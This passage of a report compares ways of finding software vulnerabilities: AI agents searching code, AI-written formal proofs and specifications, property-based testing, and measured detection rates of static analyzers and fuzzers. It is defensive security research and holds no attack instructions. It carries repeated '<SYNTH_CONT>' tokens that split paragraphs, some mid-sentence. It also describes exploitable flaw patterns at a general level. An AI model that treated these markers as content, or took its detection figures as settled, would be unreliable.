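It is safer to repeat a test on the version of the program that people use, because a debug build can give different results. Baxevanis regularly sees crashes that happen only in debug builds, and in Bergmann's tests the strongest case of one PHP flaw didn't appear in a debug build at all. OpenAI, however, considers a full demonstration on a debug build the best proof.

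A demonstration can nearly settle whether a memory error is real, because AddressSanitizer detects the error without knowing what the program is for. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 reports written by an earlier model, every one turned out to be real. They say they have no such near-perfect check for logic flaws. A test can show that the shop paid $40 twice, but someone who knows the business still has to confirm that it shouldn't have, since the shop may sometimes pay extra as an apology. The logic flaws that make the strongest case for open-ended search are therefore also the hardest to confirm automatically.

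Strict standards of proof have a drawback too. As Dolan-Gavitt points out, a validator that lets through fewer false alarms may also reject more real flaws. The 2024 audit of PHP, for example, reported a real bug that stayed in the code for two more years for lack of a working attack. Looser standards leave people with more to read. Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the company, which makes login software, scanned hundreds of code repositories with two models and accepted that this would mean more duplicates and more sorting. Cloudflare's system holds 13,841 findings from 145 repositories.

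### What a search costs and what it leaves unsearched

The cost of using the models is easier to measure than the time people spend. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run that found 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, each of which could give an ordinary user more control over a machine than they should have. The run, which also produced repairs, cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per vulnerability, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. This is probably cheaper than hiring experts to find the same vulnerabilities, but the figure doesn't include the time Linux's developers need to review the repairs.

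Averages like this also don't show how much individual results depend on luck. Carlini and colleagues ran their agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

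Speed is a problem when checking code as it arrives. Cloudflare says a full scan of a complex repository can take hours, and its longest took more than 14. So it searches its code periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper systems for checking each change. Mozilla plans to have its agents examine changes as developers make them.

An agent's results differ between runs, unlike a static analyzer's. In Cloudflare's experience, a single run of its early system found only about half of the flaws that several runs found together, and those tended to be the simpler ones. Different models also found different flaws in the same code. A team can repeat the search and switch models, but each repetition adds to the cost.

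It is also hard to say what an open-ended search has covered. When an analyzer reports nothing, the team at least knows which rules found no match. Cloudflare tries to keep a similar record by dividing each program into areas and tracking which kinds of attack its agents have tried in each. It starts with about ten kinds, and an agent adds others to suit the program. The system creates new tasks for any pairing of area and attack that has been tried little. The list of attacks is still a catalog of sorts, though written for one program, and it can't include an attack that neither the staff nor the agents have thought of.

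A completed entry shows only that an agent looked there. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know what share of flaws its system misses, because nobody has a full list of the real ones. It checks whether repeated runs still find new flaws, and they do. Baxevanis considers finding nothing in heavily audited code a real result, but the earlier AI searches of PHP are a reason not to rely too much on such a result.

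A buyer could still put some of this in a contract by requiring the supplier to run a named agent a fixed number of times and repair every flaw the agent demonstrates. The buyer would then know how much searching the supplier had done, but not how many flaws were left.

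## The case for proving stated properties

Formal verification is the third way to check a program. A person or an AI states a property that the program must have, then proves mathematically that it holds for every input the program could receive. A catalog check or an open-ended search can miss flaws of the kind it was looking for, but a proof rules out every violation of the stated property, including those nobody has thought of.

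Galois, a company that does formal verification, applies this to security in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. It argues that defenders could prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch each new one. Until recently, few had the resources to do this. A well-known success is seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. Experts proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that this took years. Galois thinks AI can now construct the proofs, which is the hardest and slowest part of the work.

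### A function and its specification

Suppose the web shop wants to prevent double refunds, so it writes a small function that decides how many cents to pay on each request.

```python
def approve(paid, refunded, request):
    if request <= 0:
        return 0
    return min(request, paid - refunded)
```

Here `paid` is what the customer paid for the order, `refunded` is the total the shop has already sent back, and `request` is the amount the customer wants back now. A specification states what the function must do. Its precondition describes the inputs the function has to handle, and its postcondition describes what must be true of the result.

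```
requires:  0 <= refunded <= paid
ensures:   0 <= result  and  refunded + result <= paid
```

The second line contains the shop's refund rule.

A test would try only a few orders and requests, but a proof can show that the property holds for all of them by considering two cases. If the request is zero or negative, the result is 0, and the total stays at `refunded`, which the precondition limits to `paid`. Otherwise, the result is the smaller of `request` and `paid - refunded`, so adding it to `refunded` can't give more than `paid`. Neither `request` nor `paid - refunded` is negative in this case, so the result isn't either.

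Proofs about real programs are long, and people make mistakes in them, so they write the proofs in a formal language where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A program called a proof checker then checks every step. Rocq and Lean both work this way. Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, lets programmers attach "requires" and "ensures" clauses to a function and uses an automatic solver for much of the proving.

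With a proof checker, nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs especially well suited to AI. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it. An informal proof in ordinary language can also help a reviewer find bugs, but it offers no such assurance. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

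GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype built with Microsoft Research, shows how this might change a reviewer's job. A team agrees on what the software should do, and an AI agent then writes the code along with a proof for Verus to check. Tests cover the parts that can't be proved. People review the intended behavior instead of every line of code. How much effort this saves depends on how much easier the specification is to read than the code, and for `approve` there is little difference.

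### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied formal verification to a large amount of existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software.

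The team reused the fuzz tests so that it didn't have to write a new specification for each library. A fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that accepts any input and passes it to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for each entry point, Claude proved that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if some condition is false.) A fuzzer looks for the same failures, but only on the inputs it tries. Claude's proofs cover every input below that size, which is far more than any fuzzer could run. Rocq's checker accepted the proofs, and the whole project took a few weeks.

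The proofs are much longer than the programs. They total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Nobody will read proofs that long, but a reviewer can check the stated property and the description of the machine, and have Rocq check the proofs.

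Trying to prove a property can also reveal bugs, because a false property has no valid proof. OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. If Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies only to the repaired version, so people who use the original get no guarantee until they install the repair.

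The proofs also depend on a simplified model of the computer. Each program runs on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a modeled version of Linux. It has only one thread, so it does one thing at a time, and it doesn't load code from other files while running. Most laptops and servers use other processors, and the proofs don't cover the same source code compiled for those, because the resulting instructions are different.

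Other teams are working on the processor problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux program from start to finish on x86, the type of processor in many PCs. The security firm Zellic believes this is the first published proof of its kind. Like Anthropic's project, the proof works on the compiled program, so a compiler mistake can't undermine the result.

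The restriction to a single thread may be the more serious limit for a web shop. Suppose a customer sends two $40 refund requests at the same moment, and the shop handles them in separate threads. Both threads look up the order before either has recorded a refund, so both call `approve` with `refunded` equal to 0. The shop then pays the refund twice, even though the function returned the correct answer for each call.

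The property is also very general. The original refund function could have passed the same kind of proof, because it exits normally after paying a customer twice. Catching that flaw would require adding an assertion about total refunds, as it would with fuzzing.

Claude did prove a more specific property in one case. It showed that the Linux code for zlib, a common compression method, follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. What the code should do was therefore already written down. Most programs, including a web shop's refund function, have no comparable standard.

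### Property-based testing

Property-based testing takes less effort than proving a stated property. A tool generates many inputs and looks for one that violates the property. For `approve`, it would generate orders and requests and check that the total refund never exceeded the payment. Passing is weaker evidence than a proof, but a failure comes with a specific input that anyone can try, whereas a failed proof attempt may only mean that the prover wasn't good enough.

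Developers use property-based testing less than ordinary tests, partly because good properties are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an AI agent. The agent reads a library's code and documentation, looks at how other code uses each function, and infers properties that should hold. It then writes and runs tests for them. When a test fails, the agent decides whether it has found a bug or made a mistake in the test.

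One bug was in a function in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. The distribution contains only positive numbers, but when the agent tested for this, it got some negative ones because of a rounding problem. Another library had a function that splits a collection of data into chunks. The agent inferred that joining the chunks should restore the original, and found that the function kept returning the first chunk. Neither bug caused a crash that a fuzzer could have detected. The developers of both libraries accepted fixes.

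The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on 100 popular Python packages. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% valid bugs and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Because they reviewed so few, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The sample also left out the fifth of reports that an AI grader had scored lowest, so the share among all 984 is probably below 56%.

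Ranking the reports helped a lot. Of the 21 that got the top score from an improved version of the grader, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. Maaz and colleagues estimate the cost at about $10 per valid bug, not counting the time people spent reviewing. If the lowest-ranked fifth of reports contained no valid bugs, the estimate would rise only to about $12.

Some of the false alarms came from properties that were reasonable but wrong. For example, the agent tested whether a function that calculates the date of Easter always returned a Sunday. For some years in the old Julian calendar, it didn't. The maintainers said this was intentional because the function handles two calendar systems, but agreed it was confusing. The agent had no way to tell from the code whether the behavior was intended.

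### What a proof can miss

The specification of `approve` has a gap. Consider this version of the function:

```python
def approve(paid, refunded, request):
    return 0
```

Suppose a shop's specification for its refund function requires only that the result is never negative and that total refunds never exceed the payment. A function that always refunds nothing satisfies it. To rule this out, the shop needs another clause requiring the function to approve the full request whenever enough money is left on the order. Until someone notices that the clause is missing, the checker will accept both this function and one that issues refunds correctly.

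A missing property is therefore as hard to see as a missing catalog entry, and properties are easy to omit. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz and colleagues illustrate their method with a test for a sorting function. The test checks that each number in the result is no larger than the next, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass.

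A proof can also rest on an assumption that the rest of the program doesn't satisfy. `approve` relies on `refunded` being the true total of past refunds. If the shop's other code never records refunds, `refunded` is always 0, and the customer can collect $40 as often as she likes, even though `approve` has been proved correct.

Tests of lean-zip show both the strength of proofs and this limit. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, according to *log who watches the watchers*. A tester then used Claude to attack it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code. The testing did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on. Someone with limited time for open-ended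 search would do well to start with the unproved parts of a system.

An AI may also prove something about the wrong program. Sometimes it reads the code, writes its own description of it in a proof language, and then proves properties of that description. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, give an example from the SysMoBench benchmark. Researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several computers in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

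Anthropic's project avoided this problem by working directly on the compiled programs. Another option is to test the description before relying on it. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had an AI translate parts of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They compared each translation with the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. They have accepted 4,071 functions so far, and their work covers 16% of CPython. It has produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

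### Specifications written by AI

If an AI writes the code and the proof, a team may be tempted to have it write the specification too. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. They ran each specification against the official tests and against "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break one another's programs. A specification had to accept every correct answer and reject every wrong one.

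The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models on 51% to 58%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. A typical mistake would be to require only that a search function return a position where the number occurs, when the problem asks for the first such position. Having another AI judge the specifications was an unreliable safeguard, because it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

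Newer models would probably score higher. But contest problems come with an exact description of what the program must do, and the web shop never wrote one for its refunds. Specifications for ordinary software are likely to be harder to get right.

A successful proof doesn't reveal these mistakes. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of AI-written specifications whose proofs Verus had accepted. Only 42.3% got through three further checks without a warning. That figure probably understates their quality, since one check raises a warning whenever it fails to prove that a specification matches the reference version. But 23.6% of the specifications failed on specific examples of correct and incorrect behavior, which is stronger evidence of a mistake. One specification, for a function that picks the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right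 length but not to come from the collection.

Wang and colleagues also selected 61 suspicious reference specifications out of 762 for review and found likely defects in 36. When they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed to match the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

Inferring a specification from the code it is supposed to check is especially risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with faulty programs and found that models were misled by the faults more often than they wrote specifications that were merely too weak. An AI that read the shop's original refund function might conclude that each refund must be no more than the price of the order. It could then prove that the function always obeys this rule, even though the function would still allow the double refund.

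Simple examples can catch some of these errors. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes AI-written specifications in Dafny, another verification language, that were wrong even though the code satisfied them, and tests exposed the mistakes. To check a test, Dafny must derive the expected answer from the specification without using the function's code. A test for `approve` might require that a first request for $40 on a $40 order gets $40. The shop's two-line specification implies only that the answer is between $0 and $40, so the test would fail and draw attention to the missing clause.

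### Testing an AI's security assumptions

An AI that reviews code for vulnerabilities also relies on assumptions about what the code guarantees. It usually doesn't state them, so when it judges a function safe, nobody can easily tell what that judgment depended on. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) has the AI write each assumption into the program as an assertion. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes the assertion fail. If it finds one, either the program has a flaw or the AI has misunderstood the program and needs to revise the assumption.

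The main example is a flaw in Little CMS, a library that converts colors between formats. The program stores the number of values per pixel in two places, and the two numbers should match. The function that appears to check this accepts one special format without comparing the numbers, but an AI reading the code may see the function and decide that the conversion is safe. An attacker can supply an image profile that sets one number to 13 and the other to 1. In a later step, the program then reads past the end of a four-byte piece of memory.

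A fuzzer would struggle to find this flaw by waiting for a crash, because the input must pass several other checks first. An assertion that the two numbers are equal fails much earlier. The system also gives the fuzzer feedback on how close it is to breaking some of the assertions, so it can work toward a failure.

In tests on known vulnerabilities, CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more of them than two other AI systems did, depending on the benchmark, the model and the competitor. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

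These results show that inferred assumptions are useful for finding flaws but are a weaker basis for declaring a program safe. The fuzzer can test only the assumptions that the AI wrote down, and if one survives, the fuzzer may simply not have run long enough to break it. An AI also decides whether each broken assertion matters, and it could dismiss a real flaw as harmless. The surviving assertions still stay in the code, where later reviewers can read them and someone could try to prove them.

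## What share of flaws catalog tools catch in ordinary software

Static analyzers seem to catch between 10% and 40% of the known vulnerabilities in ordinary software, if a catch means reporting the right kind of problem in the right place. Published figures range more widely, from 3% to around 80%. The studies used flaws from different sources and different definitions of a catch, and these choices can change the result as much as using a better tool would.

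### The measurements

Measuring a detection rate requires a list of the flaws in the code, and one way to get that list is to plant the flaws. Juliet, the test collection mentioned earlier, contains thousands of short programs, each with one planted flaw and some similar code without it. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, in *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities*, ran three commercial analyzers on Juliet and then on three real programs with 44 known vulnerabilities.

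Later studies mostly use real vulnerabilities with CVE records. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner) tested six analyzers on 27 projects containing 192 such vulnerabilities. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (Hassler, Görz and Lipp, 2025) compared five analyzers with 13 fuzzers on 112 vulnerabilities, nearly all of which were also in the earlier study. *Semgrep* (2024), which shares its name with one of the tools it covers, tested four analyzers on production code. *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2024) examined the commits (sets of changes) that introduced vulnerabilities, since reviewers usually see changes rather than whole programs.

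In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (2024), Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five tools on smart contracts that attackers had already exploited. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.

| Study | Code | Source of the true flaws | Tools | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi | Short C/C++ and Java programs | 28,781 planted flaws | Three analyzers, separately | C/C++: 25%, 32%, 59%; Java: 3%, 14%, 26% | 7–35% of sound C/C++ functions flagged; 1–19% in Java |
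| Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi | Two C programs, one Java program | 44 known vulnerabilities | The same three, separately | 7%, 14%, 18% | Up to 20,608 warnings on one program |
| Lipp and colleagues | 27 C/C++ projects | 192 known vulnerabilities | Best single analyzer | 20–53% | Not counted |
| Lipp and colleagues | The same | The same | Best combination | 31–70% | 15 points more functions flagged |
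| *Semgrep* | Production code | Known vulnerabilities | Four analyzers | 11.2–26.5% singly; 38.8% together; 44.7% for one with new rules | – |
| Charoenwet and colleagues | 92 C/C++ projects | Commits behind 319 vulnerabilities | Five analyzers | 52% for the best; 78% together | 76% of sampled warnings irrelevant |
| Hassler and colleagues | Seven C/C++ programs | 112 known vulnerabilities | Five analyzers together | 36% by automatic matching; 11% by hand | About 44,000 reports in total |
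| Hassler and colleagues | The same | The same | 13 fuzzers together | 38% | Normally none |
| Chaliasos and colleagues | Smart contracts | 127 attacks | Five tools together | 9% of attacks; 6% of losses | Many other reports, mostly unchecked |

The last column mixes several measures because nobody has a full list of the flaws in real software. A tool's report that matches no known flaw may be a false alarm or a newly discovered flaw.

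### Planted flaws and real ones

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi report that all three tools missed 27% of the C/C++ vulnerabilities and 11% of the Java ones in Juliet. These are percentages of kinds of flaw, not of individual flaws, which makes the result sound much better than it is. The C/C++ tests covered 22 kinds, and for six of them no tool caught a single example. A tool got credit for a kind if it caught just one example, so one catch among Juliet's 4,410 tests for operating system command injection would have been enough.

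The three tools caught 25%, 32% and 59% of the individual C/C++ flaws. The Java figures were lower, and they depend heavily on how they are averaged. One tool caught only 3% of the individual Java flaws, but its average catch rate across the 19 kinds of Java flaw was 36%. This is because it did well on some kinds with few tests but caught few if any of the 2,622 integer overflows, which made up a third of all the Java tests.

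A tool that catches fewer than half of the flaws can still do better than random guessing, because a coin toss for each function would flag half of the sound functions as well as half of the flawed ones. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi's comparison of rates below about 50% to random guessing is therefore misleading. The best C/C++ tool caught 59% of the flaws and flagged only 7% of the sound functions. Another tool caught 25% of the flaws and flagged 35% of the sound functions, which looks worse than chance. But it was scored more strictly than a coin toss would be, because a catch counted only if the tool named the right kind of flaw, while any report on a sound function counted as a false alarm.

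Planted flaws are often easy to find. Lipp and colleagues write that most involve a small change to a single instruction, such as reading one position past the end of a list, and that studies based on them often report detection rates around 80%. Infer, one of the six analyzers they tested, had caught 79% of the flaws in four categories of the Juliet test suite in an earlier study, but it was among the three weakest on real vulnerabilities.

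The commercial tools showed a similar drop in C. The tool that caught 59% of the planted C/C++ flaws found one of the 12 known vulnerabilities in two real C programs, but it reported the same problem in the repaired version, so it hadn't distinguished flawed code from sound code. Real vulnerabilities can also involve distant parts of a program. In Tomcat, which runs Java web applications, 19 of the 32 known vulnerabilities spanned several files, whereas a Juliet test is a page or two long.

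Planted flaws aren't always easy to catch, though, and the kind of flaw can matter as much as whether somebody planted it. On Tomcat, the three tools found 9% to 22% of the known vulnerabilities, about as well as they did on Juliet's Java tests. *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?* (2020) describes an experiment in which six analyzers searched smart contracts for planted bugs, and many of the bugs they missed were exploitable.

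### What counts as catching a flaw

Lipp and colleagues calculated their results under four definitions of a catch. The definitions differ on whether an analyzer has caught a vulnerability if it raises a warning in the same function but about a different problem.

| The analyzer must report | Best single analyzer | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, in at least one affected function | 53% | 70% |
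| The right class of flaw, in at least one affected function | 30% | 43% |
| Anything, in every affected function | 36% | 57% |
| The right class of flaw, in every affected function | 20% | 31% |

The same commercial tool comes first under all four definitions. Someone could truthfully say that it catches half of the vulnerabilities, or a fifth.

Even "the right class" is a loose standard, because the study sorted all 192 vulnerabilities into five broad classes. In one example, a function in libxml2, a library that reads XML files, measures a piece of text, adds some extra space, reserves that much memory and copies the text into it. If the text is long enough, the calculated size overflows, so the function reserves too little memory and the copy runs past the end. No analyzer flagged the faulty calculation. Three flagged the copy, in at least one case because it uses a C function known to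 be dangerous. Two also warned that the program might never release the memory, a different problem in the same broad class as writing past the end.

Hassler and colleagues tested how much this kind of matching overstates what the tools catch. They first matched reports to vulnerabilities automatically, accepting any sufficiently similar CWE number in the right function. By that standard, the five analyzers together caught 40 of the 112 vulnerabilities. Two researchers then read all 424 reports in the relevant functions and judged whether each would lead a reviewer to the actual flaw. Only 35 would, and they covered 12 vulnerabilities. The number caught by CodeQL alone fell from 31 to eight.

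The commit study shows the same pattern. Its most sensitive tool, Flawfinder, searches for calls to C functions that have often caused trouble, without checking whether a particular call is safe. It raised a warning in the flawed file in 89% of the commits and in the flawed function in 52%. In 38%, a warning in the flawed function also identified the right broad class of flaw. When Charoenwet and colleagues read a sample of 400 warnings from flawed functions, only 7% were relevant to the vulnerability in both their message and the line they flagged. Another 17% were relevant in one of those respects.

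The 78% for all five tools together is also based on only 697 of the study's 815 commits, because the team could not identify the flawed functions in the rest. The tools warned about 541 of the 697.

A warning about the wrong problem may still help by leading a reviewer to read the function that contains the real flaw. Charoenwet and colleagues tested this by simulating a reviewer who reads a quarter of the changed lines, starting with the functions that had warnings. Compared with reading in the usual order, this raised the reviewer's detection rate by at most 5.6% and sometimes lowered it, depending on the tool and how the functions were ranked. So irrelevant warnings have some value, but much too little to justify counting each one as a catch.

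### What a higher rate costs

Running several tools catches more flaws than running one, mainly because they find partly different flaws. In Lipp and colleagues' study, the best combination caught 70% of the vulnerabilities under the loosest definition of detection, compared with 53% for the best single tool. But it also flagged an additional 15% of the projects' 55,203 functions, so a reviewer would have had to check about 8,300 more functions to find 34 more vulnerabilities, or roughly 240 for each one.

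Some of that gain was probably luck. The best single tool missed 47% of the vulnerabilities, and flagging another 15% of the functions at random would catch about 15% of those, adding 7 points. The actual gain was 17 points, so the extra tools did better than chance, but perhaps only half of the gain came from their analysis.

Much of the time spent reading reports goes to false alarms. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) examined 433 alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent and found that 76% were false. The share rose above 90% when it included alarms the researchers had to discard because the surrounding code was incomplete or unavailable. Each false alarm took 10 to 20 minutes to check. If nine in ten alarms are false, a developer spends 1.5 to 3 hours on false alarms for every real bug. Even at 10 minutes each, checking all 44,000 reports in Hassler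 and colleagues' study would take more than 7,300 hours.

Hassler and colleagues had turned on every security check, which few teams would do. This gives the tools their best chance of catching a flaw but also produces the most reports. Tencent's tools similarly accept extra alarms in order to miss fewer bugs, as companies often prefer. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of reports the tools produced.

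Analyzers can perform poorly even for newer languages such as Rust, which prevents many memory errors by design. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026) tested Rust analyzers on 320 real vulnerabilities and found an average false-positive rate of 80.3%. No tool correctly detected any flaws of four kinds, including buffer overflows and division by zero.

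Better rules may help more than additional tools. *Semgrep* examined the vulnerabilities that all four of its analyzers had missed, identified code patterns that the existing rules didn't cover, and added new rules to one tool. That tool's detection rate nearly tripled to 44.7%, above the 38.8% for all four tools together. This supports the argument that a catalog can grow. But the new rules were based on those missed vulnerabilities, so the rate on unfamiliar code would probably be lower. Even with that advantage, the tool missed more than half of the vulnerabilities.

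Tools often miss flaws of a kind they have rules for. Charoenwet and colleagues found that in 22% of the commits, no tool gave a warning in the flawed function, and most of these flaws were of kinds that the tools had rules for. One missed vulnerability could let a program run code received over an insecure connection. CodeQL had rules for this, but some of them looked for functions from OpenSSL, a common security library, and the program checked its certificates through Windows instead.

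### Flaws that survived an earlier check

A vulnerability normally gets a CVE record only if it reached released software. If a tool catches a flaw during development and the programmer fixes it, the flaw never enters the data. The studies of real vulnerabilities may therefore underestimate the share of flaws that analyzers catch over a program's whole life.

Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws, and an analyzer can catch 60 of them. The team repairs 50 of those 60 before release. Researchers later study the remaining 50 flaws and find that the analyzer catches ten. They report a detection rate of 20%, although the analyzer could catch 60% of the flaws in the original code.

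This effect could be large at companies that use analyzers heavily. Hassler and colleagues cite a Meta report that static analysis accounts for 70% of the vulnerabilities the company discovers internally. The figure leaves out vulnerabilities Meta didn't discover, so it isn't a detection rate either, but it shows how different the tools can look from inside a company that fixes what they report.

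The effect was probably small in the programs Hassler and colleagues tested, because the analyzers produced so many reports that the researchers doubt the projects were using such tools. Few of the embedded projects Shen and colleagues examined ran them either. Charoenwet and colleagues examined code as it was when the flaw was introduced, which is closer to how a team would use an analyzer. But they chose commits that later led to a CVE, so they also left out any flaw that somebody caught in time.

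The data can also favor the tools, because these studies include only vulnerabilities that someone has found, sometimes with an analyzer or a fuzzer. They leave out flaws that no current method can find, so every method looks more thorough than it is.

### Different methods on the same software

Fuzzers and analyzers catch mostly different flaws. Hassler and colleagues used automatic matching to determine which of the 112 vulnerabilities each kind of tool caught. Only the analyzers caught 30, only the fuzzers caught 33, both caught ten, and neither caught 39. Together, the five analyzers and 13 fuzzers caught 65%. The total falls to at most 55, or just under half, if the analyzers are credited only with the 12 vulnerabilities they identified clearly enough for a reviewer.

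The fuzzers' share also somewhat overstates what they would catch in ordinary software, because each fuzzer had ten runs of 48 hours per program, and the test programs contained a built-in oracle for each known flaw, which ordinary programs lack. Adding more fuzzers helped little, since the best one found 37 of the 43 vulnerabilities that any of them found.

Some of the differences have simple explanations. One flaw in PHP appears only on 32-bit computers, where a number supplied by the user can be too large for the space allotted to it. The fuzzers ran on 64-bit machines, which have room for the number, so they could not trigger the flaw. An analyzer can check for flaws on both kinds of machine, but it may report some that can't occur on the one in use.

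Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four methods to one open-source medical records system: a static analyzer, an automated scanner that tests the running program, and two forms of manual penetration testing, systematic and exploratory. In systematic testing, the tester writes a plan and then carries it out, while exploratory testing has no such plan (*Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning*, 2021). The comparison between the two manual forms is close to this report's question because a written test plan works much like a checklist.

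Each of the four methods found vulnerabilities that the others missed, and exploratory testing found more severe ones. Manual testing found at least about as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated tools. This is good evidence that free exploration finds important flaws that checklists and scanners miss, but it comes from a single system, and the results depend on who did the exploring.

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe an earlier comparison of the same four methods on three health record systems. Its results were somewhat different. Systematic manual testing found the most flaws in the design, and static analysis found the most mistakes in the code. The automated scanner found the most vulnerabilities per hour. Only 2% to 26% of the static analyzer's reports were correct.

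The two comparisons disagree about which method is fastest, but both suggest that relying on just one has drawbacks. Neither gives a detection rate, because nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the systems contained.

### Smart contracts and the money lost

Most detection studies weight minor and disastrous flaws equally. Researchers can weigh flaws in smart contracts by harm, because a blockchain publicly records what attackers took. The 127 attacks that Chaliasos and colleagues studied cost about $2.33 billion.

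The five tools had checks for the kinds of vulnerability behind 32 of the attacks (25% of the total, and 12% of the losses). They detected the vulnerability in 11 cases (9% of the attacks, and 6% of the losses).

All 11 were reentrancy attacks. A contract with this flaw sends money before recording the payment. The recipient can be another program, which runs when the money arrives and immediately requests the same payment again. The result is much like the double refund, but reentrancy has a regular form that people could write rules for, in which a contract calls an outside program and only afterward updates its own records. The tools caught 11 of the 13 reentrancy attacks in the data. A flaw that depends on business logic can become easy to catch once it takes the same form in many programs.

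The two most common causes were much less regular. In 42 attacks, the contract lacked necessary logic or a basic check on its inputs. In another 29, the attacker manipulated a price source the contract relied on. None of the five tools checked for either. Chaliasos and colleagues think that tools working from properties written by people might have prevented 47 of the attacks, worth $1.12 billion, but they didn't test this.

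Zhang and colleagues, whose work Chaliasos and colleagues cite, found similar limits on what the tools can look for. They examined 462 defects from audits and 54 real exploits, and concluded that automated tools alone can't detect 79.5% of the bugs. People often summarize this as automated tools being unable to detect about 80% of exploitable bugs. The figure comes mainly from classifying the bugs by whether existing tools have an oracle for them. The remaining 20.5% are therefore bugs the tools could look for, and the share they would actually flag is probably lower.

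*Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (Iuliano and Di Nucci, 2024) lists 192 kinds of smart-contract vulnerability from the research literature. The 219 tools it reviews address 79 of them, or 41%. In the attack data, a different set of tools had checks for only 25% of the cases and flagged 9%, so the comparison is rough. Still, coverage drops substantially at each step from known classes, to classes covered by a rule, to flaws that a tool flags.

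Paid audits suggest that tools could do better. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 246 findings from 23 audits by the security firm Trail of Bits. The auditors used tools in most of the audits but found most of the flaws by reading the code, and in their reports they explicitly credited a tool with only four. Groce and colleagues judged that static analysis could plausibly have detected 26% of the findings, methods that run the program 37%, and the two together slightly more than half. Audits by two other firms gave almost the same combined share, at 51% and 52%.

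They also estimated that even much better tools would probably miss 35% of the high-severity findings, even if users put real effort into writing properties to test. But the two methods together could plausibly have caught 21 of the 27 findings that were both severe and easy to exploit. Many of these involved missing checks on inputs or on who may perform an action, and a property such as "only the owner can withdraw the funds" covers many such cases.

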